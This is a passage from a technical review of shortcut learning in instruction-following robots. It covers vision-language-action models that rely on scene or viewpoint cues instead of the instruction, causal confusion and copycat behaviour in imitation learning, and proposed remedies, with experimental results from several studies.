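This robot makes no mistakes in training because the words outweigh the lamp whenever they conflict. Any rule with w_s > |w_ℓ| gets every training episode right. But with the lamp's weight at 17% of the words' weight, a lamp more than about six times as bright as any in training would override the words if the robot's input rose in proportion to the brightness. Ahuja and colleagues prove that both pooled training and IRM can fail in this way when the cue takes values outside its training range. Adding more rooms with the same two lamp settings, even infinitely many, would not help, because all of these rules would still get every episode right. Varying the brightness during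 conflicts would eliminate some of these rules.

Ahuja and colleagues instead propose penalizing the model for the amount of information it keeps. In this example, keeping both the words and the lamp takes 1.47 bits, while keeping either one alone takes one bit, but a model that keeps only the lamp makes mistakes. They calculate that, for a model of this kind with a 90% reliable cue, the penalty can reduce the cue's relative weight to 0.001 while pooled training still has it at 0.09 or more. On an artificial classification problem with three environments, the error rate was 42% for pooled training, 45% for IRM and 0% for pooled training with the information penalty.

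The same penalty can favour a spurious cue when the right features are only partially informative. Ahuja and colleagues give an example in which the target depends on two binary features together, with some random errors, while a single binary cue predicts it more accurately. The cue takes less information to store and leads to fewer mistakes, so a preference for compact rules favours it. If the cue's reliability differs between environments, an invariance constraint can exclude it. A designer who does not know how informative the instruction is may therefore want both the penalty and the constraint, a combination Ahuja and colleagues recommend.

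## What have robots trained on many instructions learned to rely on?

Vision-language-action models are the most direct test of whether training on many instructed tasks teaches robots to follow instructions. These models use a network trained on web images and text to process the robot's camera images together with the instruction. In many recent models, a second network, called an action expert, uses the result to produce a short burst of arm movements. The robot then takes new pictures and the cycle repeats. Engineers hope that the system will retain the first network's knowledge of words such as "spoon", so that the robot can carry out requests for which no one recorded a demonstration.

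### Separate islands of data

Many of these models learn from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes that different groups recorded independently. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* examines 27 of its sub-datasets. The researchers converted the first image of each episode into a list of numbers describing its content, and measured the variety within a sub-dataset as

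S = 1 / E[exp(−t‖u − v‖²)],

where u and v are the descriptions of two randomly chosen episodes and t sets how close two images must be to count as similar. S is 1 if all the images are alike and grows as they spread out. Every sub-dataset scored far below ordinary image collections. Even DROID, whose makers had aimed for diversity, fell short by several orders of magnitude.

The sub-datasets also hardly overlap. When plotted by content, their images form separate clusters, and some sub-datasets split into several smaller ones, whereas ordinary image collections mix together. Their instructions don't overlap either, but they are worded similarly because most are about picking up, placing, opening or closing things. The images therefore differ more between sub-datasets than the instructions do. The researchers suspect that networks learn the larger difference first.

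Three policies trained on this collection consistently picked up a Coke can when asked in a simulator to put a spoon on a towel. The spoon task comes from a sub-dataset called Bridge, while the can task occurs only in another, called RT-1.

The researchers then deliberately produced the same kind of failure on a real arm with two cameras, using π0, a model already trained on a large amount of robot data. They trained it further on one instruction filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B. When they gave the second instruction from viewpoint A, the robot carried out the first. Its broad earlier training had not kept it from relying on viewpoint, which perfectly predicted the instruction in the small later dataset.

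### Measuring the link between scene and task

To explain these failures, the researchers consider a factor u that matters to the task, such as the instruction, and a factor v that doesn't, such as the viewpoint. They measure the link between the two by normalised mutual information,

Ī(u, v) = 2I(u; v) / (H(u) + H(v)),

which is 0 if the factors are independent and 1 if each determines the other. Suppose that two equally large sub-datasets have no instructions or viewpoints in common, and that within each one the two factors are independent. Proposition 3.1 then gives

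Ī(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4),

where C is the sum of four entropies, those of u and v in each sub-dataset. To see why, note that the viewpoint reveals which sub-dataset an episode belongs to and nothing else about the instruction, so I(u; v) is exactly 1 bit. H(u) is that bit plus the average entropy of u within the sub-datasets. The same holds for v, so H(u) + H(v) = 2 + C/2.

If each sub-dataset has four equally likely instructions and four equally likely viewpoints, every entropy is 2 bits, C is 8 and the measure is 1/3. If each has only one instruction and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the measure is 1.

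In the first case, the viewpoint still identifies the sub-dataset with certainty, but that leaves four possible instructions. If these require different actions in the same scene, a robot that ignores its instruction can succeed at most a quarter of the time.

The measure can also fall even when training doesn't require the robot to use the instruction. With four viewpoints but only one instruction in each sub-dataset, C is 4 and the measure is 1/2, yet every viewpoint still identifies the instruction. For an instructed robot, it is therefore safer to check directly whether the same scene occurs with conflicting instructions.

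Proposition 3.2 covers sub-datasets that overlap:

Ī(u, v) ≤ 1 − C / (C + 4 − K).

K is the sum of four fractions, one for each factor in each sub-dataset. Each is the fraction of episodes whose value for that factor also occurs in the other sub-dataset, so K runs from 0 to 4. If the sub-datasets share two of their four instructions and two of their four viewpoints, K is 2 and the bound is 0.2, while the exact value is 0.1.

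However, this formula is reliable only if the shared values are about equally common in both sub-datasets. Suppose there are two instructions and two viewpoints. The first sub-dataset uses "bring the cup" in 99% of its episodes and viewpoint A in 99%, and the second uses the other instruction in 99% and the other viewpoint in 99%. Both instructions and both viewpoints occur in each sub-dataset, so K is 4 and the formula gives a bound of zero. The true value is 0.86, because the few overlapping episodes leave most of the correlation in place.

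### Breaking the link on purpose

The researchers tested these ideas in LIBERO's simulated scenes. They built two sub-datasets, each with its own camera viewpoints, object positions and instructions, and then tested policies with the viewpoint ranges swapped. Two vision-language-action models, π0 and the smaller MiniVLA, relied less on viewpoint when the researchers widened each range of viewpoints, brought the two ranges closer together or added object positions. The policies stopped doing the wrong task before they learned to do the right one. A third policy, which received no language, did not benefit from additional object positions.

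Adding viewpoints could also hurt performance. When the researchers gave each task its own viewpoint, raising the number from two to ten, MiniVLA's success on the swapped pairings fell to zero, because the robot could now identify every task by its viewpoint alone.

On the real arm, adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, raised π0's success on the swapped pairings from 20% to 75%. Its shortcut score, a human rating of how much the robot relied on the viewpoint, fell from 0.6 to 0.

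π0 did better than the data required by extending what it had learned from the third object to the other two. Each of the two original instructions still came with only one viewpoint, so a policy could have followed the words for the third object and relied on the viewpoint for the others.

Editing existing recordings also helped. An image-generating model redrew each picture as if from the other camera, which raised success to 55% and lowered the shortcut score to 0.15. In a separate experiment on a real robot, swapping objects between pictures reduced the shortcut score from 0.8 to about 0.25. But these experiments covered only a few tasks, and nobody has shown that such editing works on all of Open X-Embodiment. The study also doesn't identify which features of that collection the policies had used to choose the can.

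### Taking the instruction away

Researchers have used two methods to test whether a robot can do its tasks without instructions. *LangForce* trained a model that never received instructions, and on household tasks it did nearly as well as the same kind of model with them. *When Vision Overrides Language* instead removed the instructions from policies that had trained with them, which tests how much a trained policy needs them.

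Both used LIBERO's four groups of tasks. In three of them, the scene usually identifies the task, but in the Goal group ten tasks share one scene. The table shows how often the models succeeded without an instruction. With instructions, they all succeeded at least 85% of the time in every group.

| Policy without an instruction | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LangForce* model, trained without language | 90.2% | 99.6% | 86.0% | 9.8% |
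| OpenVLA-OFT, instruction removed | 83.2% | 98.2% | 85.0% | 10.0% |
| π0.5, instruction removed | 68.2% | 56.6% | 71.6% | 10.2% |
| π0, instruction removed | 28.0% | 26.8% | 15.6% | 3.4% |

As the theory predicts, success in LIBERO's Goal group falls to about 10%, the rate expected from guessing, or lower. In the other three groups, some policies can complete nearly all the tasks without using the instructions, so high scores there are poor evidence of instruction-following.

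π0 also did badly in the other three groups, which might suggest that it relied on the words. But an empty instruction is itself unfamiliar to a policy that has always received one, and could disrupt its movements for that reason alone. Success without words is therefore stronger evidence than failure.

More varied recordings don't necessarily remove the problem. *LangForce* also trained models on Bridge and RT-1 data, which show many real scenes. The model without language predicted the recorded actions with an average error of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the model with language, so the scene alone predicted the actions fairly well. But in a simulator that looked different from the recordings, the model without language almost never succeeded, while the standard model with language succeeded 55.2% of the time.

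### Asking for something else in a familiar scene

Changing the instruction is a harder test because the scene and the instruction then suggest different actions. *When Vision Overrides Language* introduces LIBERO-CF, a set of 50 new but feasible tasks in familiar scenes. Given the new instructions, OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task in 0.4% of trials and the scene's original task in 78.6%. For π0.5, the figures were 13.2% and 60.9%.

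π0 completed the new task in 9.6% of trials and the original one in 45.0%, although it had averaged only 18.5% with no instruction at all. The two tests use different mixes of scenes, but the gap suggests that the empty instruction had hidden much of its attachment to the scene.

A low score on a new task could also mean that the robot can't perform the new movement. To check this, the researchers removed the object the robot had learned to fetch in each scene and kept the new instruction. Average success across the three models rose from 20% to 40%. The robots could evidently perform more of the new tasks than they had, although removing an object also makes the scene less cluttered.

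One remedy in the same study needs no new demonstrations. It computes one action with the instruction and another without it, and exaggerates the difference:

a = a_without + ω(a_with − a_without).

An ω greater than 1 gives the words more influence than usual. When a separately trained vision-only model supplied a_without, π0.5's success rate on the new tasks rose from 13.2% to 21.7%.

*LangForce* changes the training objective instead, adding a reward for

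log [π(a | x, l) / P(a | x)],

which is large when the instruction makes the chosen action much more likely than the scene alone does. This raised success in the unfamiliar simulator from 55.2% to 66.5%. It can't replace missing data, though. If every scene comes with a single instruction and the demonstrator always does the same thing there, a policy that copies the demonstrations perfectly has a ratio of 1 and earns no reward.

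### Words that trigger an old movement

Giving the instruction more influence helps only if it leads the robot to the right place. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* tested six models and recorded where the gripper first closed. When the researchers swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, five of the six models almost always reached for the requested object's old position. The sixth, π0.5, usually did too, but it reached for the new position in 42 of 200 trials.

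This result does not show whether the arm went there because of the scene or the words. A further test kept the scene the same but asked for a different object. Three models still went where the scene's original task would have taken them. The other three, π0, π0.5 and a variant called π0-FAST, took the instruction shortcut and went mostly to where the newly requested object had stood in training.

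In π0.5, the researchers could trace the two influences separately. The instruction reaches the action expert both indirectly, through the parts of the network that process the image, and directly, from the words themselves. With a stricter count that excluded ambiguous trials, the unmodified model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials. Blocking the indirect route reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. The model could locate the object and was already using that ability, but the direct influence of the words often overrode it.

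In the original scenes, where each object was still in its remembered place, blocking the direct route left 199 of 200 reaches correct.

The researchers used this finding to build a correction that strengthens the first route and weakens the second while the robot is acting. The correction raised success from 16.6% to 40.8% on LIBERO's Object tasks with moved objects, and lowered it only from 96.7% to 95.2% across the original LIBERO tasks. Exaggerating the whole instruction was less reliable because it strengthened both routes. For a tin of soup, it reduced correct reaches from 21 to 5 out of 50. The new correction did nothing for a bottle of barbecue sauce that the model could barely tell apart by name.

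*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes an even cruder link between a word and a movement. In its coffee-making task, the robot has to grasp one of two objects, named by either colour or position. The test pairs familiar words with new layouts of the objects. The model GR00T-N1.6 chose correctly every time when asked for the "top" or "bottom" object, but only 5% of the time when asked for the "red" or "blue" one. It scored far below the 50% expected from guessing because it had learned to move down when given the word "red".

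Another model, Being-H0.5, mostly took the upper object regardless of the request. It was right 100% of the time for "top" and 95% for "red" when the red object was on top, but only 30% for "bottom". Averaging these scores would make the model look moderately competent, so a useful test has to report each combination of word and layout separately.

A larger set of tests suggests that failures of this kind are typical. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5 in 381 trials with altered scenes or requests. In 69%, the robot performed a task from its training or a mixture of such tasks. It met the new requirement, at least approximately, in 27%, and moved without any recognisable plan in the other 4%.

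The policy still used vision to guide the arm's exact movements. When Chen and colleagues moved a target by 10 centimetres, the arm followed it. When they also swapped the target with another object, the arm accurately tracked the wrong object, the one now in the target's old place.

They also replaced the internal state that the action expert reads with one from a different task, without changing the actual instruction or scene. The arm then ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 trials, compared with none of 200 without the replacement, so that state influences where the arm goes. But it contains both the words and an old image, and this experiment can't separate their effects as blocking the routes does.

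### Moving the objects around

If robots remember where objects belong, the obvious fix is to move the objects between demonstrations. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders, 2026) tried this in simulation with up to 100,000 demonstrations. Five objects lay on a table, and each instruction named one to grasp. In the easiest setting, each object stayed within its own 4-by-6-centimetre region. In the hardest, any object could appear anywhere in a 35-by-50-centimetre area.

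SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, succeeded in 90% of trials in the easiest setting and 2% in the hardest. In the hardest setting, increasing the demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000 did not change SmolVLA's success rate and raised π0.5's only from 4% to 6%.

A second experiment isolates the link between objects and places. Each object appeared in three of five small regions during training and in the other two during the test, so the objects and regions were all familiar and only their combinations were new. Success fell from 44% on familiar combinations to 0% on new ones. The gripper ended within 5 centimetres of the requested object in every trial with a familiar combination, but in only 2% of trials with a new one. With three positions per object, the policy had to look at the table during training because the name alone no longer determined the place, but it still did not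 learn to find the object wherever it was.

The hardest setting is much weaker evidence about language. SmolVLA succeeded in only 15% of trials even with a single object on the table, when it had no choice to make. If it grasped equally well with five objects and chose among them at random, it would succeed in about 3% of trials, close to the 2% that Emukpere and colleagues observed. Adding a second object reduced the share of trials in which it grasped anything from 24% to 4%. They conclude that the main problem is choosing the right target, but these figures suggest that the policy had not learned to grasp reliably in that setting either.

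The amount of training also matters here. The default run had 30,000 steps with 128 examples each, or about 3.8 million examples, so it would not have covered the roughly 5 million moments in the 100,000 demonstrations even once. The result shows only that additional demonstrations did not help under this training schedule, and varied placement could still work.

On a real arm, Chen and colleagues got much better results from far fewer demonstrations. They trained one policy on 400 demonstrations divided among four layouts, so that the same instruction required different reaches, and another on 400 demonstrations of a single layout. When the objects stood in places that neither policy had seen, the single-layout policy succeeded in 3 of 40 trials and the four-layout policy in 30. Training on matching demonstrations from different layouts at the same time raised the four-layout result to 35.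 Since both policies had the same number of demonstrations, variety made the difference. The task was probably easier, though, than grasping objects scattered at random.

Training on more demonstrations of the same tasks did not have the same effect. Simulated robots trained on all of the original LIBERO demonstrations, rather than a quarter of them, still succeeded at least 34 percentage points less often with swapped objects or new requests than on the original tasks.

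Changing the required action can hurt performance if the robot can't see why it changed. Chen and colleagues created extra LIBERO demonstrations by mirroring scenes. Mirroring one group of scenes from front to back changed the correct movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image, and success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%. Mirroring from left to right instead, or shifting the objects as well as mirroring from front to back, avoided this problem.

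The benefit was also specific to what the new data varied. The mirrored scenes moved the destinations, and when an instruction named a new destination, the policy wrongly went to the old one in 3 of 30 trials instead of 29. But the training instructions in that group of tasks always asked for a bowl, so rearranging the scene could not teach the policy that the object's name mattered. When the researchers asked for another object, it still picked up the bowl, as it had before.

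### Separating the words from the scene by design

Changing the network instead of the data is another option. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DISC*, use a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. It reads only the instruction and generates a small control policy:

θ = H(l), a = π(x; θ).

The control policy receives the camera images and the arm's position but never the instruction. Generating hundreds of thousands of weights that work together is difficult, so the hypernetwork first produces a rough set and then refines it in several learned steps. Ren and colleagues argue that the structure of this design guarantees against scene shortcuts, because task information can enter the control policy only through its weights.

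This guarantee is limited, because the hypernetwork can still produce the same weights for every instruction. If each training scene has only one task, a single control policy can fit all the demonstrations by recognising the scene and performing its usual task. The design may make this harder, because the control policy has only about 0.74 million weights to store every task. But the training objective is ordinary imitation, which doesn't penalise the hypernetwork for ignoring the instruction. The generated policy could also take the opposite shortcut and reach for the place where the named object stood in training.

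DISC reached 94.3% on 90 LIBERO tasks, compared with 86.6% for the best other model trained from scratch. The comparison used the training tasks with new starting positions, so a model could score well either by following the instruction or by recognizing the task from the scene.

A more informative test used a real robot, with three objects and three containers on the same table. This gave nine possible instructions, all with the same visual context. DISC succeeded in 86.4% of trials. Octo, a model that processes words and images together, succeeded in 78.5%, and another model of that type in 57.0%. A robot that ignored the words would be right about 11% of the time, so all three models must have been using them.

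The nine tasks also shared a scene in training, which was apparently enough for Octo to learn to follow instructions without any special design. An older hypernetwork with the same separation between words and images scored only 18.5%, often because it closed its gripper on empty air. Ren and colleagues report that Octo often found the right location but held its gripper at the wrong angle. They interpret this as a sign of scene shortcuts, but it could equally be a lack of precision. Testing the guarantee itself would require training DISC in scenes with one task each and then asking for a different task, as LIBERO-CF does.

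Gerigk and colleagues keep the usual network but train it so that the scene is less useful for identifying the task, a method they call task scrubbing. They add a classifier that predicts the task from the processed images, and train the visual part of the network to make the classifier fail. As a result, the network's internal representation of the images keeps changing during training, while the instruction remains a steady signal.

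One test of scrubbing used two tasks that each had their own camera viewpoint in training. When the viewpoints were swapped, π0 without scrubbing followed the viewpoint instead of the instruction in 99% of trials and never succeeded. With scrubbing, it never followed the viewpoint and succeeded in 48% of trials. For π0.5, scrubbing worked in two of three training runs, but in the third the policy still followed the viewpoint about 90% of the time. On a real arm, where both the cup's colour and the background indicated the task, scrubbing raised success on the swapped pairings from 0% to 100% for one model and from 47.5% to 92.5% for another.

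Scrubbing did not erase the cue, since a simple classifier trained afterwards could still tell from the images which task they belonged to. The policy had learned to give the words priority over the cue. All of these experiments used just two tasks. Gerigk and colleagues also chose the strength of the scrubbing partly by its success on swapped pairings, and they have no reliable way to set it from the original pairings alone. To use the method, a designer must therefore know which cue to swap and must create some swapped examples.

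## Which cues survive when an agent copies demonstrations of many tasks?

Most of the robots described so far learned by copying demonstrations. Copying creates another kind of cue, because a demonstrator's actions change what the learner sees a moment later, and those changes are good predictors of what the demonstrator does next.

### The driver and the brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration. A network learns to drive by copying a human driver. Its camera shows the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The driver brakes for a pedestrian and keeps braking until the car stops, so the light is on in almost every recorded frame of braking. The rule "brake if the light is on" therefore fits the recordings very well. But when the network itself drives, the light is off as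 the pedestrian steps out, so the car doesn't brake and the light stays off. A second network, trained with the dashboard covered, sees only the road and drives well.

Causal confusion means mistaking something that accompanies the expert's actions for their cause. As a result, extra information can make the learner worse. If the network only had to predict what the driver does in new recordings, relying on the light would be harmless, since the light and the braking would go together there too. But when the network acts, its own decisions control the light. Training fits P(A | X), the expert's action given what the camera showed, while driving safely requires P(A | do(X)), the expert's action if X were set by intervention. For example, switching on the light by hand would not make the driver brake.

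De Haan and colleagues produced this failure in five simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill (MountainCar), controlling a one-legged robot (Hopper) and playing the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They trained two sets of learners with the same networks and demonstrations. One set also saw the previous action, either as an extra number among its inputs or as a symbol on the game screen. For the other set, random noise replaced the number, or the screen had no symbol. Both sets predicted expert actions outside the training data almost perfectly. But when they had to act, the learners that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or never caught up. In Pong, they scored lower than the others even though they predicted the expert's actions better.

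The same pattern appears in an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, which de Haan and colleagues cite. A network that received the car's past path predicted the expert's driving better than one that didn't, but it drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

### Testing many causal graphs

In MountainCar, statistical analysis of the recordings did not separate causes from correlates. The previous action carried 0.65 bits of information about the next one, more than one of the two real causes (0.38 bits) and almost as much as the other (0.71). Standard causal discovery methods test whether each feature still helps predict the next action once the preceding state and action are known. Under this test, all three dropped below 0.03 bits, which would suggest that none of them was a cause. The car's present position follows from its past position, speed and action,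 so it adds nothing to them statistically, although the expert does respond to it.

An instruction has the same problem because it stays constant throughout an episode, so its current value adds no information to its previous value. De Haan and colleagues point out that any constant goal violates the assumption behind these methods, which could therefore indicate that the instruction has no effect.

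Their remedy is to intervene. If there are n features and each may or may not be a cause, there are 2ⁿ possible causal graphs. A graph can be written as a list G of zeros and ones, and a single network can learn a policy for every graph:

π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G]).

The symbol ⊙ means the network multiplies each feature by its zero or one, so it uses only the features that G includes. Training picks a new G at random each time. If the road and the light are the only features, this gives four drivers, who respond to the road, the light, both or neither.

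The next step is to choose among the graphs. If each episode has a score, the agent can try out some of the 2ⁿ graphs and use a simple linear fit to estimate how much each feature raises or lowers the score. If there is no score, the agent can ask the expert what to do in situations where its policies disagree. A good situation to ask about would be a pedestrian in the road while the brake light is off.

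In MountainCar and Hopper, a few dozen scored episodes were enough to find the true causes and recover most of the lost performance. Expert answers recovered some of the lost performance and required far fewer questions than DAgger, a standard method in which an expert labels situations the learner gets into. DAgger needed hundreds of labels for MountainCar and tens of thousands for Hopper. In the Atari games, scored episodes helped but expert answers didn't.

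The method also depends on having separate features to switch on and off. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's three inputs together, the reward after expert queries fell from −140 to −165. Both versions also use information that the demonstrations lack, either a score or the expert's answers about new situations.

### Repeating the last action

Two successive camera images usually show a learner what the expert just did, even without a dashboard light. The learner may then simply repeat the expert's previous action, which Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. Suppose a car waits at a red light and drives off when the light turns green. A policy that always repeats the previous action is right at every moment but one, and it never drives off. Wen and colleagues suggest that this problem arises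 when the expert's actions change slowly and the learner can easily recover the previous one.

Suppose a robot arm chooses an action ten times a second. Each demonstration has five stages (reach, grip, lift, carry and release), and each stage consists of one action that lasts two seconds. Repeating the previous action then matches the demonstrator in 19 of every 20 decisions (95%), whether the request is "bring the cup", "bring the bowl" or any other with stages of this length. A robot that did nothing else would never complete a task, since it would start at rest and stay there.

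Conflicting requests in the same scene do little to break this rule, because the request matters only until the arm starts to move. If people ask for the cup and the bowl equally often, the request provides one bit of information at the first of the 100 decisions and none at the other 99.

Wen and colleagues looked for copycats in six simulated tasks with jointed bodies. They hid the bodies' speeds and gave the learner its two latest observations. They trained a separate network to predict each action from the previous nine. In all six tasks, the learner's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. In Hopper, the prediction error for the learner was about an eighth of that for the expert. The learners that were most predictable relative to the expert tended to earn the least reward, and some simulated cheetahs never started to run.

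### Accidents of one task and habits of every demonstrator

Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, describe a cue of a different kind. A person teaches a robot to pick up a coffee cup, and a bowl always stands beside the cup. Suppose the cup is at position c along the counter and the bowl is always 20 centimetres to its left, at b = c − 20. The robot could reach for

c + k(b + 20 − c),

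where k is any number. The bracket is zero in every demonstration, so a robot with k = 0, which looks for the cup, behaves exactly like one with k = 1, which reaches for a point beside the bowl. Dai and colleagues prove the general version for linear policies: when inputs are perfectly correlated, infinitely many rules fit the data, and more demonstrations with the same correlation do not narrow them down.

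If the robot's aim shifts by k centimetres for every centimetre the bowl moves, then moving the bowl 10 centimetres and leaving the cup where it is makes the robot miss the cup by 10k centimetres. It still reaches the cup only if k = 0. The bowl was where it was only because one person happened to arrange one counter that way, and training on tasks in which the bowl is elsewhere or absent can break the link between its position and the cup's.

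The previous action is different because it is useful due to the way people and machines move. An arm that is moving left usually keeps moving left for a while, whatever someone asked it to fetch. The strength of this link depends more on how often the arm chooses an action than on the number of tasks. If the arm in the example chose an action 50 times a second instead of ten, repeating the previous action would be right 99% of the time instead of 95%. Adding a few tasks with quick changes of direction, such as stirring, would weaken the link somewhat, but adding a hundred more fetching tasks would not.

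However, the previous action is an imperfect cue, so training provides some evidence against relying on it. Repeating the previous action is wrong whenever the expert changes course, and only then. If the instruction and the scene determine the right action and the robot can perceive both perfectly, a rule that uses them predicts the expert's action better than repetition does, as with other fixed but imperfect cues.

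Perception is also imperfect in practice, so the previous action has the same advantage that the lamp had over a faulty speech recogniser. If the robot could use the instruction and the images to judge correctly 90% of the time whether to continue or start the next stage, ordinary training would still teach it to always continue. Adding tasks with the same timing wouldn't change that, although better perception would.

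Designers can instead give more weight in training to changes of action. If each change gets 19 times the usual weight, repeating the previous action is correct in only half of the weighted data, and the robot should follow its perception. But it will also change its action more often when it shouldn't. Wen and colleagues later reweighted training in a similar way, according to *Aero-VPA* (2026), a study of drone flight.

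Predicting further ahead has a related effect. If the robot must predict its next 20 actions at once, repeating the last one is right for slightly less than half of them, because the action changes along the way. *BPP* (Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that predicting 50 actions instead of 10 made robots with a memory of past images much more reliable. It also tested how well task progress could be estimated from the networks' internal features. With short predictions, the error was 7.2 times as high on the robot's own attempts as on expert demonstrations, compared with 2.9 times as high with long predictions.

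### Are copycats still a problem?

Newer robot policies do not always repeat their previous actions. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, compared older policies, which predict an action directly, with diffusion policies, which start from random noise and gradually turn it into an action. In three simulated tasks, the older policies' actions were more predictable from the previous action than the expert's were, as Wen and colleagues had found. The diffusion policies' actions were less predictable than the expert's. The diffusion policies also performed worse with a long history than with a short one.

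More data can reduce that loss. Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, trained diffusion policies on three tasks that do not require memory. With few demonstrations, a long history hurt performance in two of them. The loss shrank with more demonstrations, and in one task it was no longer statistically significant with twice the usual number. They also found that the network design used in some earlier work handled long histories especially badly.

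On real robots, Mark and colleagues still found serious failures. Across four tasks that require memory, policies that saw past images succeeded in 12.8% of trials on average, slightly less than the 14.4% for policies that saw only current images. In a task with marshmallows, a robot that saw past images sometimes made the motion of dropping them into a bowl when its gripper was empty. In a task with mugs, adding demonstrations at first made the policy that saw past images worse, but with enough of them it matched the researchers' own method, which shows the policy only a few key moments from the past.

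Both of these experiments added demonstrations of a single task rather than more tasks. Mark and colleagues think the main problem is a lack of varied histories. Experts rarely make mistakes, so a robot that has just missed its target faces a sequence of events its training hardly covered. If they are right, demonstrations of failed grasps and recoveries should help more than flawless demonstrations of new tasks.

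Agents that follow written directions also run into trouble when they have to change course. *MOON* (2026) studies navigation agents that keep a record of what they have seen. This record becomes harmful when an agent strays from its route and has to correct itself. But most of the harm remained when the researchers replaced the record with copies of the current image, or even with noise, so the agents' inertia can't come entirely from copying their past actions. *MOON* clears the record when an alarm goes off and leaves the agent itself unchanged.

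### Information that more tasks don't supply

In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) randomize the starting state of each demonstration, such as the angle of a pole that the expert has to balance on a cart. A feature that the expert uses should depend on some part of the starting state that also affects the expert's next few actions. The method hides from the learner any feature that lacks this connection. The start is the best place to check for the connection because no earlier events can have produced a correlation there, whereas later almost everything is connected through shared earlier events.

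Under certain assumptions and with unlimited demonstrations, this method never hides a feature that the expert uses. It also needs no reward or expert answers. Pfrommer and colleagues tested it on the pole, where a coloured square showed the previous action, and on a two-jointed arm, where a moving dot showed it. With the pole, the method did almost as well as covering the square by hand. With the arm, it did much better than plain imitation but not as well as covering the dot, probably because the network had not fully separated the dot from other features.

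The expert's gaze is another source of information. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded people's eye movements while they played 15 Atari games and drove in a simulator. They then trained networks to copy the people's actions while concentrating the networks' internal activity on the parts of the image that the people had looked at. The eye tracker is needed only for training. Training with gaze data improved game scores over plain imitation by an average of 13% in the normal games and 27% when the games displayed the previous action on the screen. Driving scores rose by about 8% on both familiar and unfamiliar routes.

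Training with gaze did not always restore the original score. In the game Q\*bert, displaying the previous action reduced the score of plain imitation from 8,646 to 3,597, and training with gaze raised it only to 5,840. The method also assumes that experts ignore misleading features, but people sometimes glance at distractions.

In CIVIL, people show the robot what matters by attaching small markers to important objects and describing what they are doing, for instance "pick up the cup". Software hides the parts of the image that they haven't marked or mentioned, and the robot learns from what is left. A second network then learns to extract the same features from complete images, so the robot can later work without markers or descriptions. In one simulated task, the robot had to pick up a block that was never in the middle of the table during training. After 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost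 always succeeded with the block in the middle, while the other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time.

Dai and colleagues also asked ten people to teach a real robot to put a cup under a coffee machine. With the same teaching time and slightly fewer demonstrations, CIVIL succeeded in more than 77% of trials, compared with about 40% for plain imitation. This shows that markers and descriptions are worth the time they take, but it is weak evidence about spurious correlations because the other objects on the table were placed at random. Separate tests on a real arm did include such correlations, such as a bowl that was always in front of the cup in training. CIVIL did better than two other methods in all four tasks.

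Training a network to attend to the right information can also make it perform worse. In one of Mark and colleagues' simulated tasks, a robot had to enter a seven-digit code and keep track of how many buttons it had pressed. When they explicitly trained the network to recognise that count, its success rate fell from 56% to 19%. The network recognised the count with 86% accuracy in expert demonstrations, but with only 18% accuracy in its own attempts.

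Gaze, markers and a controlled start work best on cues that occupy their own part of the image, such as a bowl or a symbol on a screen. They are less suited to stopping a robot from relying on its previous action, because it can infer that action from the movement of its arm, which it needs to see. Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't designed for this problem. CIVIL even gives the policy recent arm positions, from which it can easily work out the previous action.

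Removing the previous action from the inputs may not be enough either. *Aero-VPA* withheld the last velocity command from a drone's policy, but the policy relied on the measured velocity instead. Wen and colleagues try to remove information about the previous action whichever input it comes from. As in task scrubbing, they train part of the network against an opposing network, which here tries to work out the previous action from a summary of the observations. Since the previous and next actions are often the same, hiding everything about the previous action would also hide what the robot should do next. They therefore give the opposing network the correct next action too, so the summary only has to hide what the next action doesn't already reveal about the previous one.

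The table shows the rewards in their six tasks. The fourth column also includes a limit on how much information the summary can carry.

| Task | One observation | Two observations | Two observations, with the remedy | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
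| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |

A second observation helped in five of the six tasks even without the remedy, because a single observation doesn't show how fast the body is moving. Discarding past observations would therefore be a poor solution. In Hopper, the opposing network alone more than doubled the reward, to 683, although the error in predicting the expert's actions rose more than tenfold. The improvement was not significant when the learner worked from images, as most instructed robots do.

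## Why can no number of tasks break a correlation that holds in all of them?

In every episode, the evaluator points the camera at the requested object, so a robot that fetches whatever the camera faces never makes a mistake. A robot that repeats its last action, by contrast, makes one whenever the demonstrator changes course. A short proof shows that more tasks can't separate the camera rule from following the instruction.

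### Two policies with the same record

Write x for the scene apart from the camera, l for the object that the person names and c for the object that the camera faces. Let g(a | x, o) be the skill of fetching an object o, meaning the probability of each action a on the way to it. One policy applies this skill to the named object and the other applies it to the filmed object:

π_words(a | x, l, c) = g(a | x, l)

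π_camera(a | x, l, c) = g(a | x, c).

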